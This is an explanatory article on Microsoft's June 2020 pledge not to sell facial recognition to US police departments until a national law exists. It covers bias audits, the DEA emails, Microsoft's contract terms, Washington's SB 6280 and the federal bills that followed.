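# Microsoft's June 2020 refusal to sell facial recognition to US police

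## What Microsoft announced on 11 June 2020, and why then

On 11 June 2020, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition technology to US police departments until a national law governed the technology. Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces to confirm or find out who someone is. The announcement came during the protests that followed a Minneapolis police officer's killing of George Floyd, a Black man. IBM and Amazon had made related announcements earlier that week.

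### The statement

Smith was speaking by video to David Ignatius, a Washington Post columnist. Washington Post Live, the newspaper's events business, had advertised a conversation about economic recovery, disease and social justice, with no mention of facial recognition. *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police* (Bekker, 2020) transcribes his answer at length. Smith first said that Microsoft had no US police departments as customers for the technology because of principles it had already adopted. He then made a new commitment: until the country had a national law on facial recognition "grounded in human rights", Microsoft would not sell the technology to any "police departments in the United States". The Associated Press report, *Microsoft joins Amazon, IBM in pausing face scans for police* (O'Brien, 2020), quotes the commitment in almost the same words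 as Bekker.

Smith also promised "some additional review factors" for other potential uses of the technology, beyond Microsoft's existing checks. Government Technology's *Microsoft Joins Rising Chorus Against Facial Recognition* transcribes the remark in almost the same words, and its reporter could not tell which uses Smith had in mind. ITPro's *Microsoft joins list of companies banning facial recognition sales to US police* paraphrased the remark as a plan to consider using facial recognition in other scenarios. Neither transcript supports that reading, since Smith was talking about scrutiny of such uses. Outsiders could not judge how strict the scrutiny would be. An internal committee already decided when Microsoft should sell the software to particular customers, and the company declined to publish the committee's criteria, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t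 sell facial recognition software to police* (2020).

Microsoft added little in writing that day. It sent a statement to the trade magazine CRN for the article *Microsoft Won't Sell Facial Recognition Tech To Police*, which opened with the company's two years of work on principles for the technology. A spokesperson confirmed Smith's words to VentureBeat but gave no further details. Any interpretation of the refusal therefore depends mostly on the wording of Smith's spoken answer.

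### What the software does

A facial recognition system finds the face in a picture and converts it into a string of numbers, often called a template. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar templates, and photographs of two strangers should produce dissimilar ones. The system scores how similar two templates are and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the system miss fewer true matches but mistakenly match more strangers.

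This comparison has two uses. Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether two images show the same person, as when a laptop unlocks for its owner. Identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a database to find out whose face is in an image, as when a detective compares a still from a shop camera with stored arrest photographs. Identification is the use that most concerns critics of the police.

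The same software is far more likely to produce false matches when it searches a database than when it verifies one person's identity. Suppose that it wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. At a passport gate, an impostor would get through on one attempt in 100,000. A search through a million photographs makes a million comparisons, so on average it would return about ten strangers, whether or not the person sought is in the database. An investigator may then treat one of them as a suspect.

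### Bias as the leading complaint

Accuracy was only part of the case against police use. Microsoft's 2018 blog post *Facial recognition technology* had warned that a government could use the software to track a person's movements for a month or to list everyone at a political rally. A perfectly accurate system would do both better. But in June 2020, as the country argued about race and policing, reporters and campaigners repeatedly made the charge that the software worked worst on people with darker skin.

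The best-known figures behind that charge had been published two years earlier in *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++. Gebru was working at Microsoft's research arm at the time. The researchers gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through each company's gender classifier, which labels a face male or female. Microsoft offered its classifier as part of the Face API, the service through which customers add the company's facial recognition to their own software.

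Microsoft's classifier got 6.3% of the portraits wrong overall. That average concealed most of what mattered:

| Group | Microsoft's error rate, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% |

Microsoft's classifier performed best of the three products. IBM's mislabelled the gender of 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The portraits were posed and mostly well lit, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on less controlled photographs.

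The auditors sent the companies their results in December 2017, and Microsoft released a new version 189 days later. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. The gap in error rates between Microsoft's best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.52, while IBM's had fallen only from 34.4 to 16.71. Amazon's classifier, which the first audit had left out, mislabelled 31.37% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. The one-in-five figure therefore described software that Microsoft had replaced two years before the refusal. Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, still wrote that the company's technology worked better on white men. In the re-audit that was true by a small margin, at least on this set of portraits.

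Neither audit tested identification or verification. A gender classifier labels a single face without comparing it to others, so its error rate does not measure how often a police search would point to the wrong person. A repaired gender classifier is also weak evidence that a company has repaired its face matching. Better evidence on matching came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, which in 2019 reported on 189 algorithms from across the industry. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were between 10 and 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Government Technology reported that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a leading opponent of police use of facial recognition, had cited this study against a California bill that Microsoft supported.

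Police searched some groups' faces more often than others, which made the software's unequal error rates more harmful. Buolamwini and Gebru cited a 2016 investigation of about 100 police departments, which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and to have their faces searched. At least 117 million Americans were already in police face recognition networks. A group that is searched more often will suffer more false matches, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

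### From Floyd's killing to the refusal

George Floyd died on 25 May 2020, and within days there were large protests in Seattle, near Microsoft's headquarters. On Monday 8 June, employees emailed a letter to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the executive vice-president Kurt DelBene, according to Silicon Republic's *250 Microsoft employees urge company to end police contracts* (2020). Fox Business reported in *Microsoft workers push CEO to cancel police contracts, support defunding Seattle PD* that about 20 staff in Seattle had started the letter, under the subject line "Our neighborhood has been turned into a warzone". Some 250 people signed it. They wanted Microsoft to cancel its contract with the Seattle Police Department and those with other law enforcement bodies, condemn the use of tear gas and rubber bullets on protesters, and call for the mayor's resignation, though CBS News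 noted the letter's caveat that not every signatory might agree with every demand.

The employees had objected to Microsoft doing any business with the police. Microsoft did not grant their request about contracts when it announced its refusal three days later. Smith ruled out sales of one product, facial recognition, which he said no US police department was buying from Microsoft.

On the same Monday, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress by letter that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software, and called for a national dialogue on whether the police should use the technology. On Wednesday 10 June, Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of Rekognition, its image-analysis service. That left Microsoft as the obvious company yet to state its position, and a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights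 group, publicly urged it to do so the day before Smith's interview.

Outsiders can't easily tell which of these pressures mattered most inside Microsoft. In the answer that Bekker transcribed, Smith praised IBM and Amazon by name, called their steps "obviously similar" to Microsoft's, and did not mention the employees. His answer and the order of events both suggest that the rivals' decisions mattered more than pressure from employees. Once IBM and Amazon had acted, silence would have made Microsoft look like the only one of the three still willing to sell to the police.

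### Three different commitments

The press often reported the three announcements as a single event, and several headlines called Microsoft's a ban, which would have no built-in end. Amazon and Microsoft had both announced moratoriums, which are halts that end on a set date or when some condition is met. The two moratoriums were set to end in very different ways.

| | IBM, 8 June | Amazon, 10 June | Microsoft, 11 June |
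|---|---|---|---|
| Product | General-purpose facial recognition and analysis software | Facial recognition in Rekognition | Facial recognition technology |
| Buyer | All customers | Police | Police departments in the United States |
| Duration | No end date | One year | No end date |
| What would end it | Nothing stated | The end of the year | A national law grounded in human rights |

IBM withdrew its product from all buyers, not just the police, but the phrase "general purpose" left room for custom systems. Only Amazon's commitment had an end date. Amazon hoped that Congress would legislate within the year, but the halt would lapse either way. Amazon also had more police use to interrupt, because some forces were known to use Rekognition. Microsoft's commitment could in principle last indefinitely, because it depended on Congress passing a law, which might never happen.

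The companies also gave different reasons. Krishna wrote that IBM opposed any technology used for mass surveillance or racial profiling, including other vendors' facial recognition. The think tank New America noted in *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* that Amazon did not explicitly discuss those harms. Smith framed the issue as one of human rights. He argued that Congress had to act as well as the companies, because Black Americans would not be well served if "responsible companies" simply left the market to less scrupulous sellers.

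In May 2021, with no federal law close to passing, Amazon extended its halt until further notice. IBM had left itself room to continue some facial recognition work, and in 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that it had signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometrics platform for the British government, including facial recognition for police and immigration officers.

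### An older position, extended

Microsoft had been asking for regulation of facial recognition since 13 July 2018, when it published a blog post warning that the technology could be used to track people and to list those who attended rallies. The post followed a public row over a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which Microsoft said did not involve facial recognition. Much of Smith's reasoning in 2020 was already in the post. Microsoft argued that the problem would remain if only some companies changed their practices, and that it made more sense for an elected government to regulate companies than for unelected companies to regulate a government. It also disclosed that it had turned down some customers where it saw greater risks to human rights. In 2019, Smith made public a later refusal, to a California police agency.

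Until June 2020, though, these were decisions about particular deployments. That March, John Frank, Microsoft's vice-president for EU government affairs, told ITPro that the company had rejected a US police request to put facial recognition in body-worn cameras because poor cameras and low light would produce too many errors. Frank said that systems could be accurate with good light and a high-definition camera, and that some police cases might meet Microsoft's standards. Three months later, Smith ruled out sales to all US police departments.

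## Which buyers and products the refusal covered

Smith did not define "police departments" or "facial recognition technology" in the interview. The refusal plainly covered a city police force that wanted to match faces, but whether it covered a federal drug agency or a software company that sold to the police was less clear. Microsoft had decided some borderline cases before 2020 and settled others later in its contracts.

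### Case by case before 2020

In April 2019, Smith described three of these decisions at a Stanford University conference. Reuters reported his remarks, and VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software* reprinted them. A California law enforcement agency had asked for facial recognition in its officers' cars and body cameras so that they could scan the face of everyone they pulled over and check it against a database of suspects. Microsoft refused because, Smith said, the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men, so officers would hold innocent women and minorities for questioning more often than other people.

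Microsoft also declined to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the non-profit Freedom House had rated not free. But it did supply the technology to an American prison. Smith said the company had concluded that the environment would be limited and that the technology would make the prison safer. A Microsoft spokesman would not name the customers the company had turned down.

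These decisions depended more on the setting than on the type of customer. At a traffic stop, officers scan strangers in whatever light there is, and a false match can lead to a detention. A prison knows who its inmates are and presumably searches a much smaller set of faces, which means fewer false matches.

Microsoft objected to the California plan for reasons that better engineering might remove. Smith blamed the training data, and the problems that Frank later described to ITPro, perhaps about the same request, were technical too. In December 2018, Microsoft had stopped short of ruling out sales to the police. The 2020 refusal, by contrast, applied however good the software became. Smith's wording did not require Microsoft to end the prison contract, because a prison is not a police department.

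### The Drug Enforcement Administration emails

On 17 June 2020, six days after Smith's interview, the ACLU published emails it had obtained through a public records lawsuit about Microsoft's dealings with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that enforces US drug laws. In the accompanying press release, *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System*, the ACLU said Microsoft "aggressively marketed" the technology between September 2017 and December 2018. The heavily redacted emails, posted by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2020), show interest from both Microsoft and the DEA.

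The DEA's chief technology officer wrote on 15 September 2017 that he was bringing in a team from Microsoft's Redmond headquarters to discuss uses for the company's media services. He was also "kicking off a pilot project" and wanted sample recordings to try. Microsoft rents out computing, storage and ready-made AI services through its cloud platform, Azure. Azure Government, the version for public agencies, then had only some of those services, but its security clearance allowed the DEA to use it for sensitive law enforcement material.

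DEA staff attended a workshop at Microsoft's office in Reston, Virginia, on 1 November 2017. The agenda included translation, transcription and facial recognition in video. In a follow-up email that afternoon, a Microsoft employee listed the Face API among the products on show, noted that it could "develop a face database", and asked how to take the next step on a prototype. A DEA agent soon asked for a second, more technical session. One of his colleagues particularly liked a tool that blurs faces in video.

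The ACLU wrote that the DEA "piloted the technology", but BuzzFeed News found it unclear whether anyone had built a prototype after the 2017 meetings, or whether the DEA had gone ahead with Microsoft's AI services at all. The best evidence for a pilot is a message of 20 November 2018, whose sender reported a recent "proof of concept" (a small trial) that used transcription, translation and facial recognition. The sender wrote of extending "our cloud environment" and working with Microsoft's AI team, which sounds more like someone working for the DEA, although BuzzFeed News appears to treat the message as another pitch by Microsoft.

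Someone probably tried Microsoft's facial recognition software, but the emails do not show whose faces they used or whether any came from a real investigation. A DEA employee wrote in December 2018 that technical staff had mentioned several possible uses of facial recognition, but that none had "come to fruition" as of about August. Agency lawyers who checked that same week understood that the DEA did not use facial recognition. "Piloted" is fair if it means a technical trial, but the emails do not show agents using Microsoft's software in their cases.

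The DEA's reason for not buying is less certain than the press release suggests. According to the ACLU, the agency had apparently not bought the technology as of November 2018, partly because it worried about criticism of the FBI's use of face recognition. The emails about the FBI date from 11 and 12 December, after the DEA's acting administrator had met Justice Department privacy officials. They show that the criticism worried the agency, but the legible parts contain no decision against buying and no reason for one. An agent who tried some of the Azure services, mainly out of interest in voice recognition, also ran into practical difficulties. He gave up because Microsoft had designed the services for companies to build into their own website code.

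The DEA did not buy facial recognition from Microsoft, but its staff used Clearview AI, a service built on photographs scraped from social media. BuzzFeed News had seen data showing that more than 20 users associated with the agency had run about 2,000 Clearview searches by February 2020.

The emails were news in June 2020 because Microsoft would not say whether the refusal covered federal agencies like the DEA, as ACLU attorney Nathan Freed Wessler complained. BuzzFeed News asked whether Microsoft was already supplying federal law enforcement and got no immediate comment. *Microsoft Facial Recognition Stance* (2020), in Redmond Channel Partner, used the heading "Fed Sales Not Excluded". That is also the natural reading of Smith's words, because Americans usually use "police department" for a city's or county's force and call the DEA, the FBI or Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) an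 agency.

### From selling to using

Like "police department", "sell" was a loose term. Customers build the Face API into their own software, so a software company could buy the service and sell its own product to a police department, and Microsoft could still truthfully say that it had sold nothing to the police.

Microsoft's Azure product terms are broader than Smith's promise about sales. They forbid a customer to use Azure facial recognition if the customer is a US police department or allows use "by or for" one. "By" covers a department that uses another company's software with the Face API inside it, while "for" covers a contractor that runs searches and gives the department the results. The rule applies only to Microsoft's own facial recognition, so it does not stop other companies from running police products on Azure that do not use it.

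On 21 June 2022, Microsoft added a second control, Limited Access, which required new customers to apply before they could use facial recognition in the Face API, Computer Vision and Video Indexer. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to get approval for their particular use or lose access. Microsoft also began that day to retire software that guessed a person's gender, age or emotional state, including the gender classifier that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested.

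In its guidance on the Face API, Microsoft uses "facial recognition" to mean only identification and verification. Detection, which finds the faces in a picture, is a separate function and needs no approval under these rules. Redaction, the face-blurring tool that had interested the DEA, needs none either. Neither function can identify a person, so it is reasonable to treat them differently from facial recognition. The distinction matters when reading news reports, because a customer can use a Microsoft product that finds faces without using one that identifies them.

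### How the wording changed

The police rule now appears in several Microsoft documents, and its wording sometimes differs. Each version below prohibits use "by or for" the police body named in the last column.

| Document | Services covered | Barred use | Police body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure product terms, 2026 | Azure facial recognition | Any | "a police department in the United States" |
| Face API code of conduct, replaced in 2025 | Face API | Any | "a police department in the United States" |
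| Azure OpenAI terms, May 2024 | Azure OpenAI Service | Facial recognition | "a police department in the United States" |
| Enterprise AI code of conduct, 2025 | All Microsoft AI services | Facial recognition, including identification and verification | "a state or local police department in the United States" |

The May 2024 terms covered a new kind of product, Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. One of these models can interpret pictures, so a customer might try to ask it who was in a photograph. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* explains that the earlier terms had already barred every user, including US police, from identifying or verifying people by their faces. The new terms therefore took away nothing that US police had been allowed to do, although several headlines presented them as a ban on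 police use. Because the new wording singled out US departments, police elsewhere may have been allowed some uses that the old terms barred.

Microsoft did add one worldwide limit, which barred all law enforcement bodies from using the service for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. Microsoft's example was an officer on patrol using a body-worn or dashboard camera to check passers-by against a database of suspects. This is close to what the California agency had asked for. The clause leaves out fixed cameras in controlled places, such as a back office, as a TechCrunch passage quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Bans US Police Departments From Using Enterprise AI Tool* pointed out. Because it covers only real-time use, it also appears to leave out later searches of recorded footage.

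In February 2025, Microsoft merged its separate codes of conduct for generative AI, the Face API and synthetic speech into one. These contract documents list what customers may not do with Microsoft's AI services. The new code kept the worldwide rule on mobile cameras and extended the US police rule to every AI service it covers, but it narrowed that rule for the Face API. Microsoft's old *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* barred US police from using the service for anything, even face detection, while the new code bars them only from facial recognition.

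The other change was the addition of "state or local". Microsoft did not mention it in the code's summary of changes, where it said it had consolidated three documents and "removed redundancies". The new wording leaves much less room than the old for argument about federal agencies with police powers. One could still read the addition as a clarification, since few people would have called the DEA a police department anyway.

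Microsoft's documents remain inconsistent. The latest version listed in the code's history, version 2.0 of 1 April 2025, kept the phrase. Microsoft's 2026 guidance on the Face API uses both forms. A warning near the top refers to "a police department in the United States", and a later passage refers to state or local police. Neither form settles every borderline case. A county sheriff's office, for example, does police work but is not called a police department.

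### What federal agencies may do

Federal agencies still face other restrictions. Under the 2025 code, all customers need Microsoft's approval to identify or verify people by their faces. They also need people's valid consent to identify them in real time or track them persistently. The rule on mobile cameras applies to "any law enforcement", which includes federal agents.

Microsoft also publishes a list of the uses it approves for public bodies. Law enforcement or court officials may use face matching to help prosecute or defend a suspect whom officers have already caught, provided that a government authority has specifically authorised it, the courts are independent and the suspect is not a minor. Other approved uses include finding missing persons, identifying victims of crimes and responding to life-threatening emergencies. The list gives police no general permission to identify an unknown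 suspect from a picture, which is a common kind of search.

Microsoft still treats federal agencies much as it did before 2020, reviewing the proposed use and deciding whether to allow it. But its approval does not exempt state and local police from the rule against them.

### Enforcement

Microsoft relies partly on customers' own declarations. Anyone who sets up the Face API must agree in the Azure portal that it won't be used by or for a US police department. Limited Access adds some vetting. Microsoft offers the service only to customers who work directly with its account teams, approves them at its "sole discretion", and may ask them to verify their information again.

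Microsoft may immediately suspend a customer who breaks the rule in the Azure product terms. It may also, at its discretion, cut off access for anyone who violates the code of conduct, and anyone who suspects abuse can report it through a web portal. The code does not provide for outside audits or a public list of violations, so outsiders have little way to check whether the police rule is being followed, particularly when a department gets the technology through a contractor.

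In September 2025, Microsoft applied a different rule to a government customer, disabling some services for an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported on the mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls.

### ICE and the leaked files

In February 2026, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published reports based on leaked files about ICE, the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. According to Windows Central's summary, *Microsoft Azure data usage by ICE triples* (2026), the data ICE held on Microsoft's servers grew from about 400 terabytes in July 2025 to almost 1,400 by January 2026. The files indicated that ICE was using Azure AI Video Indexer and Azure Vision, which can search video and images for words, objects and faces, but did not list what kinds of information the agency was storing.

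The leaked files do not establish that ICE used Microsoft's face identification. Video Indexer has many other features, most of which need no special permission. Microsoft offers face identification only to customers whose application it has approved, so an agency could use Video Indexer without being able to identify faces.

ICE does use facial recognition. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes Mobile Fortify, a smartphone app that immigration agents in Minnesota used to scan the faces of people they encountered and search several government databases. Neither Windows Central nor the Reuters report by Singh (2026) connects the app with Microsoft. If the app ran on Microsoft's software, it would probably break the worldwide rule on mobile cameras. The rule against US police departments, at least as worded in the 2025 code,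 would not apply because ICE is not a state or local body.

Microsoft responded to the reports by saying that it provided ICE and its parent department with "cloud-based productivity and collaboration tools" through partners, that its terms did not allow the mass surveillance of civilians, and that it did not believe ICE was engaged in it. Employees had already raised concerns. In December 2025 the company reportedly told staff that it had no current contracts supporting immigration enforcement. A month later it confirmed that it had contracts with ICE, but said that it had no AI contracts "tied specifically to enforcement activities". Microsoft did not say in any of these answers, as Singh and Windows Central report them, whether it had approved ICE for face identification. It called on Congress, the executive branch and the courts to draw "clear legal lines" on how law enforcement may use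 emerging technologies.

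## The condition of a national law grounded in human rights

Smith did not say what a national law "grounded in human rights" would have to contain, but Microsoft had published detailed proposals for legislation in December 2018. Ten weeks before the refusal, the company praised a Washington State law that closely followed those proposals.

### What Microsoft asked for in 2018

Smith set out the proposals on 6 December 2018 in a speech at the Brookings Institution, a think tank that Microsoft helps fund, and in a Microsoft blog post, *Facial recognition*. He wanted governments to begin legislating in 2019 on bias, privacy and state surveillance.

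To reduce bias, the law would make sellers document what their software could and could not do, in terms customers could understand. Sellers would also have to let independent testers check the software for accuracy and unfair bias and publish their findings. Trained people would have to review the software's results before anyone used them to make a "consequential" decision, such as one that could take away a person's freedom.

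To protect privacy, businesses would post a conspicuous notice wherever they used facial recognition to identify customers, and customers who then entered would be treated as consenting. Microsoft conceded that consumer groups might want more, and that European law already went further on consent.

Only one proposal dealt specifically with the police. It would require officers to have a court order, or an emergency involving imminent danger of death or serious injury, before using the software for "ongoing surveillance of specified individuals in public spaces". Microsoft put this rule under the heading "Protecting democratic freedoms and human rights", so it is the nearest thing to a definition of the phrase Smith used in 2020. The rule would limit when officers could follow a named person from camera to camera, but a detective could still search a database for the face of an unknown suspect.

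Microsoft also adopted six principles for its own conduct: fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. Some of its commitments were mild, such as to "strive" to treat people fairly and "encourage" private customers to obtain consent. Microsoft made a firmer commitment on surveillance, promising not to deploy the technology where it believed people's democratic freedoms would be at risk. It aimed to put the principles into effect by the end of March 2019. Smith was presumably referring to them in June 2020, when he credited the company's principles for its lack of police customers.

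### Washington State's SB 6280

Washington, Microsoft's home state, was early to turn the proposals into law, but its legislators first considered a stricter bill. In early 2019 a bipartisan group proposed barring state and local government from using facial recognition until certain conditions were met, including a report from the state attorney general certifying that the systems in use were equally accurate for people of different races. Microsoft opposed the bill, according to Tom Simonite's *Microsoft Wants Rules for Facial Recognition* (2019), which the privacy blogger Dissent reposted.

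In March 2020 the legislature passed a different bill, SB 6280. Its sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft when the legislature was not in session, and GeekWire called the company a "key lobbyist" for the bill. Governor Jay Inslee signed it on 31 March, and it took effect in 2021.

The law applies to state and local agencies, including the police. Smith described its main duties in Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*. Before an agency starts using the software, it must file a public notice stating what it will use the software for. It must also tell the public how often the system makes false matches, how those errors might affect different groups, and what it will do about error rates above 1%. Agencies must hold community meetings, train their staff and have a person review results before making certain important decisions. Suppliers must allow independent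 testing. The authorities must tell criminal defendants before trial about any use of facial recognition.

An agency generally needs a warrant for ongoing surveillance, for real-time or near-real-time identification, and for persistent tracking. A court order is enough if the only aim is to find or identify a missing person or to identify a dead person. Agencies need neither in "exigent circumstances", which Smith described as a high threshold in state law. Agencies may not use the software to record people exercising First Amendment rights such as free speech and assembly.

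Some descriptions made the warrant rule sound stricter than this. GeekWire wrote that police needed a warrant to use the software in any investigation, except in an emergency. Washington Senate Democrats announced that the law limited the technology to gathering evidence of serious crimes under a warrant. But Smith's summary applies the warrant rule to surveillance, live identification and tracking. So does *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which researches policy for Congress. On that reading, a detective still needs no warrant to search a database for the face in a stored photograph. The law went further than Microsoft's 2018 proposal, which covered only the continuing surveillance of particular people.

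Smith called the law "an early and important model" and praised legislators for considering both whether and how agencies should use facial recognition. The ACLU of Washington thought the public had never had a chance to decide whether agencies should use it at all. In its *ACLU-WA Statement on Insufficient Facial Recognition Regulations (SB 6280) Becoming Law*, the group objected that agencies could go on using racially biased software "with few restrictions". It also criticised Inslee for vetoing a task force that would have given affected communities a say.

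Other critics pointed to what the law left out. OneZero's *A Microsoft Employee Literally Wrote Washington’s Facial Recognition Law* noted that it put no limits on selling facial recognition to the police. Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law* reported that it gave individuals no right to sue. The state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs had also opposed the bill, for roughly the opposite reasons to the ACLU's.

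### Regulation or prohibition

Critics saw the refusal as part of a campaign for more laws like Washington's. They argued that Microsoft wanted the law to let police use facial recognition under rules, and was backing bills in several states that would do so. Withholding sales until Congress acted therefore added to the pressure for the kind of law the company preferred.

Microsoft wanted a law that permitted police use. It had lobbied for SB 6280 and against the stricter bill of 2019, and Smith wrote in favour of "regulating its beneficial use". The evidence that Microsoft was backing bills in several states comes largely from its opponents. On the day of the refusal, the ACLU (2020) called on Microsoft to stop supporting bills in multiple states that would "legitimize and expand the police use of facial recognition", and said a coalition had defeated one of them in California earlier that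 month. Government Technology also reported that Microsoft supported a California bill, apparently the same one.

It is harder to show that the refusal helped Microsoft's side. Microsoft said it had no US police customers, so the refusal could put pressure on Congress only by influencing opinion. Opponents of police use could exploit that influence too. The ACLU argued that lawmakers could no longer deny the danger when even the makers of facial recognition refused to sell it. Two weeks later, an announcement from Rep. Ayanna Pressley's office, *Reps. Pressley, Jayapal, Tlaib, Clarke & Sens. Markey, Merkley Announce Legislation* (2020), cited the technology companies' pledges in presenting a bill to stop government use.

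Microsoft replied that only a legal minimum could prevent a commercial "race to the bottom". Smith said in the speech transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Facial Recognition* (2018) that without one, companies would have to choose between behaving responsibly and gaining market share. Microsoft had turned down some deals and did not want the market to "tip" towards competitors that had thought less about the matter.

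This is a good reason to want a law that binds every seller, and Smith was open about the commercial interest behind it. But a ban on police use would also end the race for police contracts, so to justify preferring regulation, Microsoft also had to show that police use did enough good to be worth keeping. Smith's most striking example was a trial in New Delhi, where police identified almost 3,000 missing children in four days. He also argued that governments would learn faster if they began with modest rules and added to them later.

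The ACLU of Washington had answered Smith's proposals within a week, in *The best way to prevent a surveillance state is not to build* (2018). It thought he had wrongly assumed that facial recognition was bound to spread. It argued that testing for bias would not be enough, because police would still use the software alongside records shaped by years of heavier policing in some communities. It added that a notice on the door would not amount to consent if the only grocery store in the neighbourhood scanned its customers' faces.

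The group also doubted that a court-order rule would restrain the police. It said that officers had often ignored similar emergency provisions after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and that a rule about tracking "specified individuals" left them free to scan everyone. SB 6280 later partly addressed the second objection by requiring a warrant for real-time identification.

The ACLU of Washington based its case for a federal moratorium largely on timing. Dozens of police agencies in the state already had access to some form of the technology, and the group argued that the public could not properly debate whether to allow it while it was spreading so fast. Smith had similarly warned that the facial recognition "genie" would be much harder to put back in the bottle after five years. That warning supports a halt at least as well as it supports light regulation. But a halt would also prevent useful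 police searches, including those for missing people, unless the law made exceptions.

### Which laws would end the refusal

Microsoft itself would decide whether a law met the condition, since Smith named no outside judge. A new law would not automatically remove the police rule from Microsoft's contracts, so the company would have to rewrite them.

A federal version of Washington's SB 6280 would almost certainly meet Microsoft's condition. Smith had written that the state was the first jurisdiction to adopt facial recognition rules "to protect civil liberties and fundamental human rights", which is close to the language he used in June. If Congress passed such a law, Microsoft could sell to police departments, although its principles would still allow it to refuse particular buyers.

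A federal ban on government use would also be a national law, and its supporters defend it on civil rights grounds. If it covered every police department, whether Microsoft's refusal had ended would hardly matter, because the police could not lawfully use the product. But the main bill of this kind would directly bar only federal agencies. It would withhold certain grants to press states and cities to do the same, so a police department willing to give up the money might still be free to buy. Microsoft could claim that the condition had been met and sell to that department, but this would be a perverse result of a law meant to discourage such purchases. Smith more likely meant a law that would make police use acceptable.

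Microsoft's condition is hardest to apply to a weak federal law that overrides stricter state and local rules. The Congressional Research Service lists many rules that such a law could displace. Washington and Colorado require a warrant or court order for some uses, Vermont, Portland and Boston have strict limits, and Oregon and New Hampshire ban facial recognition with police body cameras. If the federal law had no rule on tracking people in public, Microsoft could reject it under its own 2018 standard. But Congress could enact everything Microsoft asked for in 2018 and still override Boston's limits. People in Boston would then have less protection than before, and Microsoft could still say that its condition had been met, since Smith's wording did not address state law.

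### The bills in Congress

Since June 2020, members of Congress have introduced several bills relevant to Microsoft's condition. Only some of them would apply to the police departments that the refusal covers.

| Bill | Introduced | What it would do | Effect on police departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act | 2020, 2021, 2023, 2026 | Halt federal use | Indirect, through grants |
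| Facial Recognition Act | 2025 | Regulate law enforcement use | Direct |
| H.R. 3782 | 2025 | Bar the federal government from using facial recognition to verify identity | None |
| ICE Out of Our Faces Act | 2026 | Bar two immigration agencies from acquiring or using facial recognition | None |

Supporters introduced the moratorium bill on 25 June 2020, two weeks after the refusal. The House was due to pass the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, a broader police reform bill, the same day, according to *Jayapal Joins Rep. Pressley and Senators Markey and Merkley to Introduce Legislation* (2020), from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office. According to Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020), the halt on federal use had no time limit, and the grants at stake for state and local police came from the federal Byrne programme.

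Although their supporters disagree, the bill and the refusal are both meant to last until Congress writes rules. Reason (2021) explained that the 2021 version of the bill would last until Congress passed a law setting minimum accuracy rates, among other things. In the meantime, the bill would stop federal agencies from using any facial recognition, while the refusal stops only Microsoft from selling its own to police departments.

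The sponsors reintroduced the bill in March 2023 (Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use*, 2023) and again on 25 September 2026. The latest version, described in IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026), would cover identification by voice and gait as well as by face. Courts could not admit information that agencies had collected in violation of the bill. Unlike SB 6280, it would let people sue over the unlawful use of their data. States and cities could still pass their own laws.

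The Facial Recognition Act, which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2025, comes closer to what Microsoft asked for. It would regulate police use without banning it. According to the Congressional Research Service, police agencies using the technology would have to undergo annual tests for accuracy and bias by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. If the bill passed, Microsoft would have to say whether it counted as "grounded in human rights". But LegiScan's *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since the House sent the bill to committee on the day Lieu introduced it.

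According to *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act would ban ICE and Customs and Border Protection from using facial recognition and require the deletion of data they had already collected. The act would not govern police departments.

Congress had passed none of these bills by late September 2026. The Congressional Research Service stated in November 2024 that no federal law specifically governed police use of facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *US election rolls over unresolved biometrics oversight debates*. In its May 2026 report, the Service still treated regulation as something Congress might consider. In September 2026, IANS wrote that the country had no single comprehensive law on the technology. The pending bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before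 its term ends in January 2027.

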